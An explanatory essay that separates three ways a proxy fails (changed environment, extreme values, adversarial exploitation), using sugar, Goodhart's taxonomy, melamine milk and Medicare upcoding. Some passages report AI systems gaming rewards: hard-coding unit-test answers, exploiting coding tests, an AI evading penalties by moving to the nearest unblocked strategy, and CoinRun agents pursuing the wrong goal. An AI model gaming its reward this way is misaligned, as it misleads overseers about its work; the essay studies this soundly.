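# Supernormal stimuli, distribution shift and adversarial exploitation as three ways a proxy fails

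## What is a proxy, and what does it mean for one to fail?

A proxy is a signal or measure that stands in for a goal that is too slow or too vague to pursue directly. Schools use exam scores as a proxy for learning. Central banks in the 1970s targeted money supply growth to control inflation. Animals use taste as a proxy for nourishment. Developers train chatbots on scores that stand in for the quality of an answer. A proxy works because it correlated with the goal in the conditions where somebody chose it or natural selection shaped it. It fails when following it no longer achieves the goal.

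A proxy can fail in several ways. The environment may change so that an old signal leads to the wrong thing. A person or a process may push the proxy to values far outside the range in which it was reliable. Or another party may supply the proxy without the goal, as when a student memorises last year's exam paper. Writers on evolution and artificial intelligence often group all of these under one heading, usually "Goodhart's law" or "superstimuli", which makes it hard to say what went wrong in a given case.

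"Goal" here means what a selecting or learning process is supposed to achieve. Evolution's goal is reproductive fitness, roughly how well a design leaves copies of itself in later generations. "Supposed to" is shorthand, since natural selection doesn't plan. In *The Past Explains the Present*, the evolutionary psychologists Tooby and Cosmides (1990) complained that biologists kept forgetting this and slid from "evolution favours fitness" to "organisms try to maximise fitness". In their account, an organism blindly runs the programs it inherited, and whether those programs still promote fitness depends on how closely the present resembles the past.

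### Why natural selection produced tastes and drives

*Origins of domain specificity* (Cosmides and Tooby, 1994) argues that no animal could have evolved to want descendants and work out for itself how to have them, mainly because it could never find out how well it was doing. The effects of an action on fitness show up over generations, long after the animal has to choose. A person who had to learn from experience that snakes are dangerous might be killed in the process, and nobody can discover the genetic harm of inbreeding by trying it a few times.

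Their best example concerns help between relatives. The biologist W. D. Hamilton showed in 1964 that a tendency to help kin can spread only when C < rB, where C is the cost to the helper and B the benefit to the relative, both counted in offspring, and r is their degree of relatedness, which is one half for full siblings. Suppose that helping her full brother would cost a woman three offspring and gain him four. Three is more than half of four, so selection works against helping. She can't observe this for herself, and the relatives she would learn the rule from have reason to tell her otherwise, because their interests differ from hers. Her brother's genes do better from her help whenever half her cost is below his benefit (1.5 against 4), and their mother's do better whenever the full cost is below the benefit (3 against 4).

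There is also no single mark of success that she could learn to recognise. Sex with a close relative is a serious error, but refusing to help a close relative is often an error too, so neither "avoid kin" nor "favour kin" is right in every part of life. A mind that began with no built-in preferences would also have to compare more possible actions than it had time for.

Natural selection avoids this problem because it does not have to observe anything within a lifetime. Designs that led to more surviving offspring became common, whatever the reason, so animals accumulated tastes, fears and drives that had tended to go with reproduction. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), a paper on reward in natural and artificial intelligence, notes that reproduction is not itself a primary reinforcer, the term in behavioural psychology for something an animal finds rewarding without having to learn that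 it is. Sexual pleasure and contact with offspring are primary reinforcers. Animals can still use a great deal of intelligence to satisfy their drives. As the essay *Willpower, Human and Machine* observes, evolution installed hunger and left the hungry person to work out that they could open a refrigerator for a slice of Swiss cheese.

Cosmides and Tooby were arguing against psychologists who saw the mind as one general-purpose learner, and researchers still disagree about how many specialised mechanisms it contains. Their narrower point holds either way. No ancestor could have guided its behaviour by counting its future descendants, so selection had to work through something more immediate.

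The drawback is that a drive does not adjust when it stops serving its function. The LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors* suggests that if taste buds tracked fitness, people whose diets are high in calories and low in vitamins would start to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers disgusting, but this does not happen.

### Why designers train on a measurable reward

A machine-learning designer starts with a goal but no way to write it down exactly. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) treats this as normal in the field, because the true reward is too complex to codify and the system therefore optimises an approximation. For a large language model, the approximation usually comes from human ratings, labels from another AI model, or a program that checks the output.

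G is how good an answer really is, and M is the score it receives in training. If M is ten points too high for every answer, training on it does no harm, because the best answer still scores highest. Training goes wrong when M ranks answers differently from G. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) defines a misspecified reward as one that fails to preserve the ranking that the true objective would give. For example, a correct but blunt answer might deserve 8 and a wrong but confident one 3. If raters who cannot check the facts give them 6 and 7, training will favour the wrong answer.

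Automatic checks have the same weakness. Programmers test code with unit tests, small programs that check whether the code returns the right result for certain inputs. A model can pass these tests by writing the expected results directly into the code. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) lists this as an example of reward hacking, which means getting a high reward without doing what the designer wanted.

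The parallel with evolution is useful but inexact. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) points out that an engineer provides the reward function in AI research, whereas theories of animal motivation have to trace drives back to evolution. A trained system can therefore fail in two ways. The reward may be a poor proxy for what the designer wants, and the system may learn to pursue something other than the reward. The first failure has no real counterpart in evolution, because fitness doesn't approximate anyone's further aim. Sweet taste corresponds to what the trained system has learned to pursue, and only loosely to the reward function it was trained on.

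### Goodhart's law and its four mechanisms

The best-known statement about failing proxies comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for the money supply to control inflation, and each tended to pick the measure of money that had been most steadily related to national income. By 1975 many of those relations had broken down. The British economist Charles Goodhart remarked that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". A Reserve Bank of Australia bibliography traces Goodhart's law to his paper on British monetary management, in the volumes from a July 1975 conference in Sydney.

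The familiar wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," came later, in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997), which dealt with the auditing of British universities. She had found the idea in the work of Keith Hoskin.

Neither sentence explains why the collapse happens. In a first-person account reposted online as *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart describes the original remark as a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation. Some weakening was to be expected, because the oil shock and the inflation of 1973–74 had disturbed the whole economy. But Goodhart was struck that the breakdown looked most extreme for the measures the banks had chosen as targets. The original case therefore involved both a changed environment and the pressure of control.

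Scott Garrabrant, an AI alignment researcher, separated the possible mechanisms in a 2017 post, *Goodhart Taxonomy*, and illustrated each with basketball.

| Type | What goes wrong | Basketball example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing the highest proxy score also chooses the luckiest measurement error | The best player is only 6 ft 3 in; a random seven-footer in their twenties would probably not be as good |
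| Extremal | Selection reaches proxy values at which the old relation to the goal no longer holds | Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 ft 11 in, needed leg braces to walk |
| Causal | Acting on the proxy changes it without changing the goal | Someone who wants to be taller notices that tall people play well, and takes up basketball |
| Adversarial | Another agent with a different goal arranges for the proxy to look right | Aspiring professionals lie about their height |

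In every example except the causal one, a recruiter wants skill at basketball and uses height as a proxy for it; in the causal example, height is the goal and skill is the proxy.

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as one in which optimisation makes the statistical relation between a goal and its proxy collapse. The strength of the effect depends on optimisation pressure, which is how hard somebody searches or selects for a high proxy value.

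Their model of the regressional type is M = G + noise. If true ability and noise are independent, follow bell curves and vary equally widely, a candidate who scores 4 points above average is, on average, only 2 points above average in true ability, and the rest of the score is luck. This happens with every imperfect measure. The failure is mild, since under this model the top scorer still has the highest expected ability.

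Extremal failure occurs when a proxy stops tracking its target at extreme values. A gauge may measure wind speed well up to its design limit but read too low beyond it, misleading people in the strongest storms, when accurate readings matter most. Causal failure occurs when someone changes the proxy in a way that doesn't affect the target. If a teacher raises grades by altering them, for example, the grades become a worse measure of learning and nobody has learned more. Adversarial failure is defined by who causes it, so it can work through any of the other mechanisms. A single case can therefore belong to two of the four types.

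Researchers still use the list. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) credits it with separating harmless drift from optimisation that seeks out the gap between proxy and goal. Manheim and Garrabrant warn that their categories do not match what Goodhart first discussed. In his post, however, Garrabrant calls the adversarial type the main mechanism behind the original law, and Goodhart's account gives that some support, since it mentions people who adjust their behaviour to meet a target.

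The list also omits a case that matters for evolution. Every type on it begins with somebody selecting or intervening, so a proxy that fails only because the climate changed is not a Goodhart effect under this definition.

### One remark about sugar, three meanings

Distribution shift, a term from machine learning, is a difference between the situations in which a system was formed and those it now meets. The term doesn't imply harm, because the system may cope well with the new situations. Evolutionary mismatch, a term from biology, is harm from a trait that evolved in one environment and now operates in another. Tooby and Cosmides describe a possible example from Israeli kibbutzim, where unrelated children grew up together in small groups and later showed little sexual interest in one another. They argue that closeness in early childhood was a reliable sign of kinship for ancestral humans,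 but that children in the kibbutz grew up close without being related.

A supernormal stimulus draws a stronger response than the natural stimulus for which the response evolved, as when gull chicks peck more at a painted stick than at a realistic model of a parent's head, or male butterflies prefer a paper dummy to a female. The definition concerns only the strength of the response. Writers on AI tend to use the term less precisely. The *Superstimuli* entry on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, restricts the term to modern inventions and makes harm part of the definition.

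The common remark that "we crave sugar because of evolution" can mean three things. It can mean that the craving has stayed the same while the surroundings have changed. Sweet food was scarce and is now cheap, so an appetite that once kept people fed makes them overeat. This mismatch would exist even if nobody had invented anything sweeter than an apple. The remark can also mean that a candy bar is sweeter than anything the taste evolved to judge, which is why Garrabrant classifies sugar under the extremal type. Or it can mean that food companies have learned what the human palate responds to and design their products accordingly to increase sales.

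The same candy bar may involve all three failures, and popular accounts seldom distinguish them. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers* gives one of the clearest explanations of why taste misfires. It mentions that the taste bud's context has changed, that a scoop of ice cream exceeds anything in the ancestral environment, and that people live under constant advertising. Explaining why people overeat requires working out how much each contributes, but the essay doesn't need to do this because its subject is the difference between a drive and its evolutionary cause.

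### Failure depends on the goal

Whether a proxy has failed depends on the goal it is judged against. Sexual desire was a workable proxy for reproduction while sex regularly led to children. A couple who use contraception satisfy the desire but have fewer children or none, so the proxy has failed by the standard of genetic fitness. It may still have served the couple's wellbeing very well, since they keep the pleasure and closeness and choose for themselves whether to raise a family.

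Cosmides and Tooby write that in evolutionary biology, the function of a trait is only what it contributed to its own spread in ancestral environments, and that whether it makes anyone happy plays no part in explaining why it exists. Their example is sexual jealousy, which may have evolved because it promoted reproduction and may do nothing for the wellbeing of anyone who feels it. So a drive can increase fitness while harming the person who has it. The opposite can also happen, as when someone benefits from using contraception but reduces their fitness.

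The same care applies to machines, whose proxies are usually judged by what the designer intended. A recommendation system that keeps people scrolling may do exactly what the company wanted and still leave its users worse off.

Overeating is a simpler case because it can fail by both human standards at once. Eating far more than the body needs may make a person ill, less able to enjoy life, and likely to have fewer children.

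## How can one tell which of the three failures has occurred?

The human taste for sugar can illustrate all three failures, as well as the regressional type. The essay *Goodhart's Imperius* used it as an example, and Garrabrant replied in a comment that "Goodhart's law" covers several different things here. He then applied the example to each of them in turn. In every case, the goal is how much good the food does the eater.

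At level 0 the world has simply changed. Choosing food by sweetness worked in the ancestral environment, which had no pure sugar, but it no longer works in the modern one.

Level 1 is the regressional type. There are many fruits to choose from, and their sugar and nutrient contents are closely correlated. Someone who picks the sweetest will still reliably get less nutrition than someone who could pick the most nutritious directly. Garrabrant was reluctant to call this Goodhart's law, since it is only the loss that comes from using a proxy.

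Level 2, the extremal type, adds one fruit that is pure sugar. This fruit is too rare to affect the overall correlation. A person who wants reasonably sweet fruit will almost never pick it, but someone who searches hard for the sweetest fruit will find it and get no nutrients.

At level 3, the failure is adversarial. Nutrients are scarce, and a rival wants a larger share. The rival knows that the eater chooses food by its sugar, so they invent candy and trade it for the eater's fruit.

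Readers have disputed whether sugar is a good example, but the distinctions do not depend on it.

### Did the optimisation cause the change?

The same candy can be involved in a level 0 or a level 2 failure, depending on why the candy exists. Garrabrant counts a changed environment as a Goodhart failure only if the optimisation produced the change, as when the world is full of sugar because people went looking for sugar. If a drought had left only sugary plants, the failure would be at level 0.

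Machine-learning researchers make a similar distinction. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) calls a shift endogenous if it results from using a predictive model, and exogenous if it comes from elsewhere. For example, an ageing population changes the data a medical model receives, but this shift is exogenous because the model did not cause the ageing. If a disease forecast leads officials to slow the disease, the shift is endogenous because the forecast changed the outcome it was predicting.

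Lee and Zrnic (2026) point out in *Partially Performative Prediction* that real shifts usually have mixed causes. In their formal version, a share 1 − α of the new data responds to the model in use, and a share α changes for outside reasons such as seasons, policies or markets. Outside changes keep altering which model is best, while strong feedback can keep repeated retraining from converging. Lee and Zrnic take α as given, so their framework defines precisely what "partly self-inflicted" means but offers no way to measure how much of a particular shift is self-inflicted.

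The answer also depends on whose optimisation counts. Garrabrant's "we" covers all the people who bred, refined and bought sugar over many generations. A child who walks into a candy shop today did none of that, so the shop is an outside change for the child, even though it is a result of humanity's own search.

### The formal definitions

Manheim and Garrabrant describe the types in general terms. A regulator wants states of the world with a high goal value G but can see only a metric M, so the regulator sets a threshold c and accepts any state in which M ≥ c. Raising c applies more optimisation pressure. In the sugar example, the states are foods, M is sweetness, and a fussier eater has a higher c.

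Extremal failure takes two forms. In *model insufficiency*, the assumed relation between M and G was an approximation that was good enough over the observed range. For example, an analyst may fit a straight line because the curve in the data is too slight to notice. A high c then selects the cases where the curve matters.

In a *change of regime*, the relation was correct over the observed range, but a different one applies beyond some boundary a:

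- G = M + x, where M ≤ a
- G = M + y, where M > a

If x is 0 and y is −50, the metric is exactly right up to the boundary and 50 too high just past it. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of the relation between height and wind speed, which changes above the atmospheric boundary layer, the layer of air nearest the ground.

Adversarial failure needs a second agent with its own goal, G_A. In the simplest case, the regulator's metric is M = G + X, where G is the regulator's goal and X is error. The agent moves first and selects states in which G_A × X is high, including states where G_A and X are both high. (The product is also high when both are negative, but the regulator's threshold tends to screen those states out.) When the regulator then selects for high M, it favours high X, which now comes with high G_A, so the agent gets what it wanted without falsifying any measurement.

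In other cases the regulator creates the opponent by offering a reward, which in effect adds M to the agent's goal. Manheim and Garrabrant call these cobra effects, after a possibly untrue story that the British in colonial India offered a bounty for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it.

### A worked example

The following model is invented, and its numbers describe no real food. A food contains s units of sugar and n units of other nutrients. The eater always takes the food with the most sugar. Its value to the eater is

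G = s + n − 0.04s²

The last term is the harm from sugar, which grows faster than the benefit. In ancestral fruit n = s, so the value is 2s − 0.04s². A fruit with s = 4 is worth 7.36 and one with s = 8 is worth 13.44, so choosing the sweeter one works. The harm is easy to miss here because it lowers the first fruit's value by only 0.64 and the second's by 2.56.

If sugar (s) and nutrients (n) match only roughly, the eater suffers some regressional loss. For example, the eater picks a fruit with s = 8 and n = 6, worth 11.44, over one with s = 7 and n = 10, worth 15.04. This loses 3.6 in value, though both fruits are still good food.

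**(a) Changed environment.** Now suppose the eater already has enough energy, so each unit of sugar subtracts one unit of value instead of adding one. The first term becomes −s. The original two fruits are unchanged, but they are now worth −0.64 and −2.56, so both do harm and the sweeter one does more.

**(b) Extreme values.** The original formula and n = s still hold, but much sweeter food has become available. Value rises to a peak of 25 at s = 25, then falls to zero at s = 50 and to −24 at s = 60. This is model insufficiency, because "sweeter is better" was a good approximation only for the fruit the eater's ancestors knew.

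**(c) Adversary.** A seller who saves money on nutrients offers candy with s = 9 and n = 0. It has slightly more sugar than the best fruit, so the eater takes it and gets 5.76 instead of 13.44. An ordinary fruit with s = 9 would have been worth 14.76. The eater loses because the candy has displaced something better, even though the candy is not harmful in itself and its sugar content is hardly unusual.

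In all three cases the eater follows the same rule and does badly. Three tests can separate them.

| | Ordinary fruit, picked at random | Value as sugar rises | If the seller leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed environment | Harmful: −0.64 and −2.56 | Falls from the start | No difference |
| Extreme values | Still good: 7.36 and 13.44 | Rises to 25, then falls | No difference |
| Adversary | Still good: 7.36 and 13.44 | Drops suddenly at the candy | The eater returns to fruit worth 13.44 |

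### Does the proxy fail on ordinary options?

The first test removes the effect of selection. An investigator randomly samples options of the kind that were common when the proxy formed and checks whether higher proxy values still go with higher goal values under current conditions. If they do not, the environment has changed, and selecting less strongly for high proxy values will not restore the old relation.

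Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, developed a related statistical test for prediction models. They compare a model's errors on the kinds of case that appear in both the old and the new data. If the model does worse on these shared cases in the new data, the relation between inputs and outcome has changed. If it does worse on cases that were rare in the old data, the cause is unfamiliar inputs. Their method also identifies a third possible cause, which is that familiar but difficult cases have become more common.

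In one experiment, researchers trained a model on census data from West Virginia to predict whether people had jobs. It was right 70% of the time there and 61% in Maryland. The method attributed a substantial part of the drop to a changed relation, meaning that people who looked alike in the data had different chances of having a job in the two states. In another experiment, the researchers trained a model only on people aged 25 or under and applied it to the general population. The method correctly attributed most of the drop to people unlike those in the training data.

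The first experiment also shows how such a test can mislead. The researchers had deliberately left out data on education, and people in Maryland tend to be more educated. When they added education and retrained the model on West Virginia, the model reached 70% in Maryland as well. Much of the apparent difference between the states was therefore due to the missing education data.

The same could happen with the candy in case (c). An investigator who recorded only sugar would find that food with s = 9 was much less valuable than the old relation predicted, and might conclude that the environment had changed. If the investigator also recorded nutrients, they would find that the original formula still gave the right value and that the candy was an unusual food.

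Ordinary options may also be hard to find. Cai and colleagues can compare old and new conditions only for cases that occur in both. If candy has driven fruit out of the shops, a random sample of today's food is mostly candy, and the seller's work looks like a change in the environment. Mateusz's *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions* groups adversarial exploitation and distribution shift together as "transfer failures", where a relation held when somebody learned it but no longer held when they used it. That grouping makes sense from the eater's point of view, but it does not help anyone who wants to know whether to look for a seller.

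Mateusz also allows that a proxy may have been wrong from the start. One example in the post is the "blue zones", regions famous for their very old inhabitants, where more recent evidence points to poor records and fraud. Such a proxy would fail on ordinary options even though nothing had changed, so the test needs evidence that the proxy once worked. For an evolved taste, that evidence has to come from reconstructions of ancestral life.

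Finally, the result may differ from person to person. Sweet fruit could still suit a labourer who burns a lot of energy but harm an office worker, and the average across both might barely change. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) presents a method for finding subgroups in which a model's performance has dropped sharply. An expert must decide beforehand how small a group and how small a drop are worth reporting, so even a careful answer about whether the environment has changed depends partly on judgement.

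### Does the harm appear only at high proxy values?

The second test varies how hard somebody selects. If moderate selection still helps and strong selection hurts, the failure looks extremal.

*Goodhart Taxonomy* illustrates this with points on a plane, each with a proxy value and a goal value that tend to rise together, all inside a large circle that marks what is possible. Somebody draws points at random and keeps the one with the highest proxy value. At first, drawing more points improves the chosen point on both values. After an enormous number of draws, the chosen point lies at the edge of the circle, where the proxy is as high as it can go and the goal is only average, because the boundary now determines the result instead of the correlation.

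Data from the ordinary range may contain no warning of this. *The Three Levels of Goodhart's Curse*, an earlier mathematical version that its author now marks as out of date, has a simple example. The proxy is a whole number from 0 to 1,000, and the goal equals the proxy except when the proxy is 1,000, where the goal is 0. Picking at random from the ten highest scores gives an average goal value of 895.5, while always picking the highest gives 0.

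A collapse at the top does not rule out an adversary, though. An opponent needs to corrupt only the highest proxy values, because the chooser will take those. The same post describes a hypothetical company that rewards programmers for each line of code they write, and a programmer who runs a script to produce thousands of useless lines. On a graph of usefulness against lines written, the damage would appear at the far end, just as it does when no one is cheating. Conversely, the candy in case (c) is only slightly sweeter than fruit, so an investigator who looked for trouble only at s = 60 would miss it.

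Ordinary measurement error can produce the same pattern. When ability and error both follow bell curves, the top scorer still has the highest expected ability, but that result depends on the shape of the curves. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) discusses heavy-tailed errors, where very large errors are much more common than a bell curve would allow. If the goal has the heavier tail, stronger selection continues to help. As the error's tail grows heavier relative to the goal's, selection becomes useless and then, in some settings, harmful, because more of the highest scores come from huge errors. An investigator would then see harm only at high proxy values and call it extremal, although the cause was noise. Telling the two apart requires measuring the same options again. A lucky error should mostly disappear on a second, independent measurement, whereas food with s = 60 will be just as sweet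 and harmful the next day.

The shape of the decline can also help. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) tracked a language model while it trained against a reward model, a network that learns from human judgments to score answers. Where the scores favoured long answers, true quality peaked early and then declined while the score kept rising. In coding tasks, the score and true quality diverged sooner and much more abruptly. Once the model discovered how to exploit the tests, its score rose sharply and its real performance fell below its level before this stage of training. A gradual decline suggests that the proxy was optimised beyond the range where it tracks quality, and a sudden one suggests a loophole, though neither pattern shows that an outside party put the loophole there.

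### Does somebody gain, and does the failure return once blocked?

The third test is whether a person or organisation profits from the failure and adapts when someone tries to stop it. Suppose the law in the food model required every food to contain some nutrients. The seller could respond by adding half a unit to the candy, which would then be worth 6.26 instead of 5.76, whereas the law would have no effect on a drought.

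Milk producers in China watered down their milk and added melamine, an industrial chemical rich in nitrogen, so that it appeared to contain a normal amount of protein. In 2008 tainted infant formula killed six children and made more than 300,000 ill. A food-testing executive quoted in Fox News' *China on alert for leather protein in milk supply* said that some producers turned to protein extracted from leather scraps once laboratories could detect melamine. Leather protein is very hard to recognise as an additive because it is real protein from a cow, so inspectors look for residues of the chemicals used to cure the leather.

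DW's *"Leather milk" scare* (2011) reports that the government had banned the substance from human food in February 2009. The next month the authorities closed a dairy in Zhejiang province after finding it in the company's products. It is unclear how far the practice spread. Spot checks on 7,406 batches of fresh milk in 2010 found neither additive, though the executive thought they were more likely to be in milk powder. The motive is clear in this case, but the evidence for a second round of cheating comes mainly from one dairy and one expert.

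A failure can also come back without a rival. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* imagines programmers who build an AI to make people happy and find that it plans to give them heroin. They penalise heroin, and it switches to cocaine. They penalise every known drug, and it sets out to invent a new one. They forbid it to administer drugs, and it plans to pay humans to do it. Each time, it moves to the most similar option that the new rule does not cover. The article predicts this wherever a system searches for the highest score, there are too many options to list, and nobody has fully specified what people value. Tic-tac-toe has few options, so a ban on the centre square leaves no similar move to exploit.

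A failure can also recur without an adversary. Someone who gives up candy, for example, may drift towards sweet drinks without any help from a seller. Recurrence therefore shows that the pressure behind a failure is still there, but not where it comes from.

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends that any report of reward hacking in a machine-learning system state whether the behaviour persists after the loophole is closed. That is a good way to find out whether the behaviour depended on one particular flaw. If the system then finds a different flaw, it may have a goal of its own that conflicts with the designer's, which would make it an adversary in Manheim and Garrabrant's sense. Or it may only be carrying out the designer's own search for a high score. Closing loopholes one at a time cannot show which explanation is correct.

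The other half of the test is finding who gains, but profit alone proves little, since a grocer also profits from selling good fruit. *Who's Gaming the System?* (Chang, Warrenburg and colleagues, 2024) examines a case where the profit is obvious but the cheating is still hard to measure. Private insurers in Medicare, a US public health programme, report their members' diagnoses, which the government uses to calculate the insurers' payments. Some insurers report extra diagnoses, a practice known as upcoding that costs taxpayers more than $12 billion a year.

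An insurer that reports a lot of illness may be cheating, or it may have sicker members. In one of the paper's invented examples, the first insurer reports that 10% of its members have a condition when 5% do. The second reports about 14% when the true rate is 12%. The first is much more willing to cheat, but an auditor who went by reported rates would investigate the second. False reports also stop standing out once many insurers make them.

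Chang and colleagues prove that nobody can calculate exactly how willing an insurer is to cheat from its reports without knowing the true rate. But they can rank insurers by that willingness by estimating what each would have reported about the same patients. This assumes that the insurers face the same payments and costs and have comparable patients. In real Medicare data, the ranking correlated with the prevalence of for-profit healthcare providers, a link researchers already suspected. An auditor can therefore use the third test to decide which insurers to investigate first, but not to measure how much of the damage each one caused.

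### When more than one failure is present

The types overlap, and Garrabrant himself has sorted similar cases differently. *Goodhart's Imperius* describes a dieter who finds bad readings so unpleasant that he stops noticing the bathroom scale. Garrabrant's comment put this at level 2, since the dieter has moved into a situation where the reading no longer tracks his weight. But *Goodhart Taxonomy* gives someone who avoids the doctor so as not to hear bad news as a possible example of the causal type. That post also gives a check for causal failure, which disappears if one selects cases where the proxy is already high instead of acting to raise it. People who happen to have had no bad news from a doctor may well be healthier than average, but avoiding the doctor doesn't make anyone healthier.

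When failures combine, it can be impossible to work out how much each contributed, even with perfect information. For example, the ancestral fruit with s = 8 has a value of 13.44. If only one thing changes, that value falls by 16 when the eater already has enough energy, by 37.44 when sugar and nutrients both rise to 60, and by 8 when the nutrients are removed. These separate losses add up to 61.44, but if an eater who already has enough energy is sold food with s = 60 and n = 0, the value falls to −204, a loss of 217.44.

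The other 156 comes from the combination. Already having enough energy causes a loss of 16 if the food is fruit and 120 if it contains 60 units of sugar, and a seller who leaves out the nutrients removes 60 units from the sugary food, compared with 8 from fruit. How much of the loss one attributes to the seller, the sweetness or the changed environment depends on the order in which one counts them.

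## When does a proxy fail because the environment changed, and is contraception such a case?

Birds on remote islands often evolve to have no fear of mammals. This does them no harm while the island has no mammalian predators, and it may help, because a bird that doesn't watch for danger has more time for everything else. When people bring rats or cats, the birds don't try to escape, because the island has changed and their behavior hasn't. Nobody bred them for tameness, they are not drawn to anything extreme, and the cats did nothing to seem harmless.

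Lloyd, Rao, Wilson and Sober discuss these birds in *Evolutionary Mismatch and How To Evaluate It* (ProSocial World, 2024), a tutorial that dates from 2012. They define a mismatch as a case where a trait T, which evolved in an environment E1, causes harm in a different environment E2 that it did not cause in E1. For the birds, T is fearlessness, E1 is the island without predators and E2 is the same island with predators.

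The trait need not have been useful in E1. Fearlessness may have been an adaptation, or fear may have decayed because selection didn't maintain it, as happened to eyesight in cave animals. The harm need not reduce fitness either. A disease of old age may barely affect how many descendants someone leaves, but Lloyd and colleagues still count it because people suffer from it. They exclude traits that turn out to be harmless or useful in the new environment.

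### What it takes to show a mismatch

To support a case well, researchers identify the population and the trait, and give some evidence that the trait is inherited. They also show that the trait existed in the earlier environment (E1) and what it did there, and that it does harm in the later one (E2) and how. Lloyd and colleagues treat support as a matter of degree, so each piece of evidence strengthens the case. Researchers have most of this evidence for aquatic insects that lay their eggs on solar panels, because they can still experiment with both water and panels.

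Human diseases are harder cases. Atherosclerosis, the build-up of fatty deposits in the arteries, may hardly have existed before agriculture, so it can't be the trait that evolved in E1. The trait must be some older feature of human digestion or immunity that reacts badly to something in modern diets. Evidence from the Trobriand Islands suggests that diet matters. People there eat a largely pre-agricultural diet, and those with the most fatty deposits have about as many as the least affected people on a Western diet. This doesn't show which food is responsible, and infection and ageing are rival explanations.

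People who were in the womb during a seven-month famine in the Netherlands, near the end of the Second World War, later had more diet-related disease than those born earlier or later. Lloyd and colleagues favour the explanation that a fetus uses its food supply to predict how much food it will have in later life, and develops a metabolism to suit. Food before birth was a good proxy for food in adulthood as long as shortages tended to last. But these children grew up with plenty to eat after the famine, and their bodies had prepared for scarcity. Hunger may instead have simply damaged them. If the prediction explanation is right, though, nothing in the fetus malfunctioned, and a researcher who looked only for damage would miss the cause.

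The remedy also depends on the mechanism. Conservationists often cannot teach island birds to be afraid, so they have to remove the predators or breed more fearful birds.

### The coin at the end of the level

Machine-learning researchers use the term goal misgeneralization for a similar idea, in which a learned system still acts competently after a distribution shift but pursues something other than the intended goal. The standard example comes from CoinRun, a simple video game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to test whether agents could handle levels they had never seen. The character starts at the far left, must get past obstacles and enemies, and is rewarded only for collecting a coin at the far right.

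In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on this game by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and a reward strengthens the ones that work. During training, the coin was worth 10 points and always lay at the right-hand end of the level, so going right earned the same reward as getting the coin. The researchers then moved the coin to random places that the agents could reach. The agents still dodged the enemies and jumped the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

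The agents might instead have been heading for the wall beside the coin, so the researchers made the wall permeable to check. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it continued through. Yet the agent's critic, a second network that estimates how much reward to expect from each position, gave its highest estimates just before the wall. The two parts of the agent had learned different proxies, neither of which was the coin.

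An agent that runs right will often hit the coin by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper on the same problem, a standard agent collected the coin in 59.13% of levels. A program that chose randomly between moving straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right collected it in 55.50%. Shah, Varma and colleagues (*Goal Misgeneralization*, 2022) repeated the experiment and found that making the coin invisible hardly changed the agent's score. The success rate of nearly 60% was therefore almost no evidence that the agent was pursuing the coin.

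Langosco and colleagues also built a maze where the agent earned its reward by reaching a yellow diagonal line. They then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, and it picked the gem 89% of the time. Whether this is a failure depends on what the designer wanted, because training never separated colour from shape.

Another of their games is closer to the evolutionary case. An agent collected keys to open chests and was rewarded only for opening the chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to pick up every key. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect keys it had no use for. Langosco and colleagues compare this with people, who care more about food and love than about how many descendants they have.

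### A correct reward and an intact ability

The reward in CoinRun was correct. The agent was rewarded only for reaching the coin, so it scored poorly when it ran past. A reward is misspecified when, for example, a rater scores a confident wrong answer above a correct one. Langosco and colleagues point out that a system with a misspecified reward behaves badly but scores well, whereas a system whose goal has misgeneralized scores poorly on the reward it was trained with. An investigator can therefore tell the two failures apart by applying the original reward to the new behaviour.

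The agent's ability also survived the change. Shah and colleagues show how this differs from a loss of ability. Their agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, which varied between episodes, and in training a partner often showed the way. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it lost its ability and got stuck. When they swapped the partner for one that always took a wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully from sphere to sphere, collecting repeated penalties. It did worse than a program that moved at random, even though it could observe the penalties.

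Making a system more capable does not fix this kind of failure. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a system that plans by predicting the results of its actions. Better predictions would help it act more competently in a new environment, but if it were planning for the wrong goal, they would also help it achieve that goal.

Shah and colleagues define the failure by behaviour. The system must be able to achieve the intended goal in the new setting but act consistently with some other goal. Researchers can check the first condition by seeing whether a little extra training is enough for the system to achieve the intended goal. The definition does not require an inner desire or any representation of the goal.

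Behaviour alone is not always enough to classify a case, though. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice when someone asked how to steal from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues suggest that its training may have included few harmful requests, so that "give an informative answer" had always earned the same reward as "give an informative answer unless it would do harm". But the raters had been told to put helpfulness first, so they may have preferred such answers, in which case the reward was at fault. Only the training records could settle the question. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that both problems can also occur together, when designers specify a goal imperfectly and the system then misgeneralizes as well.

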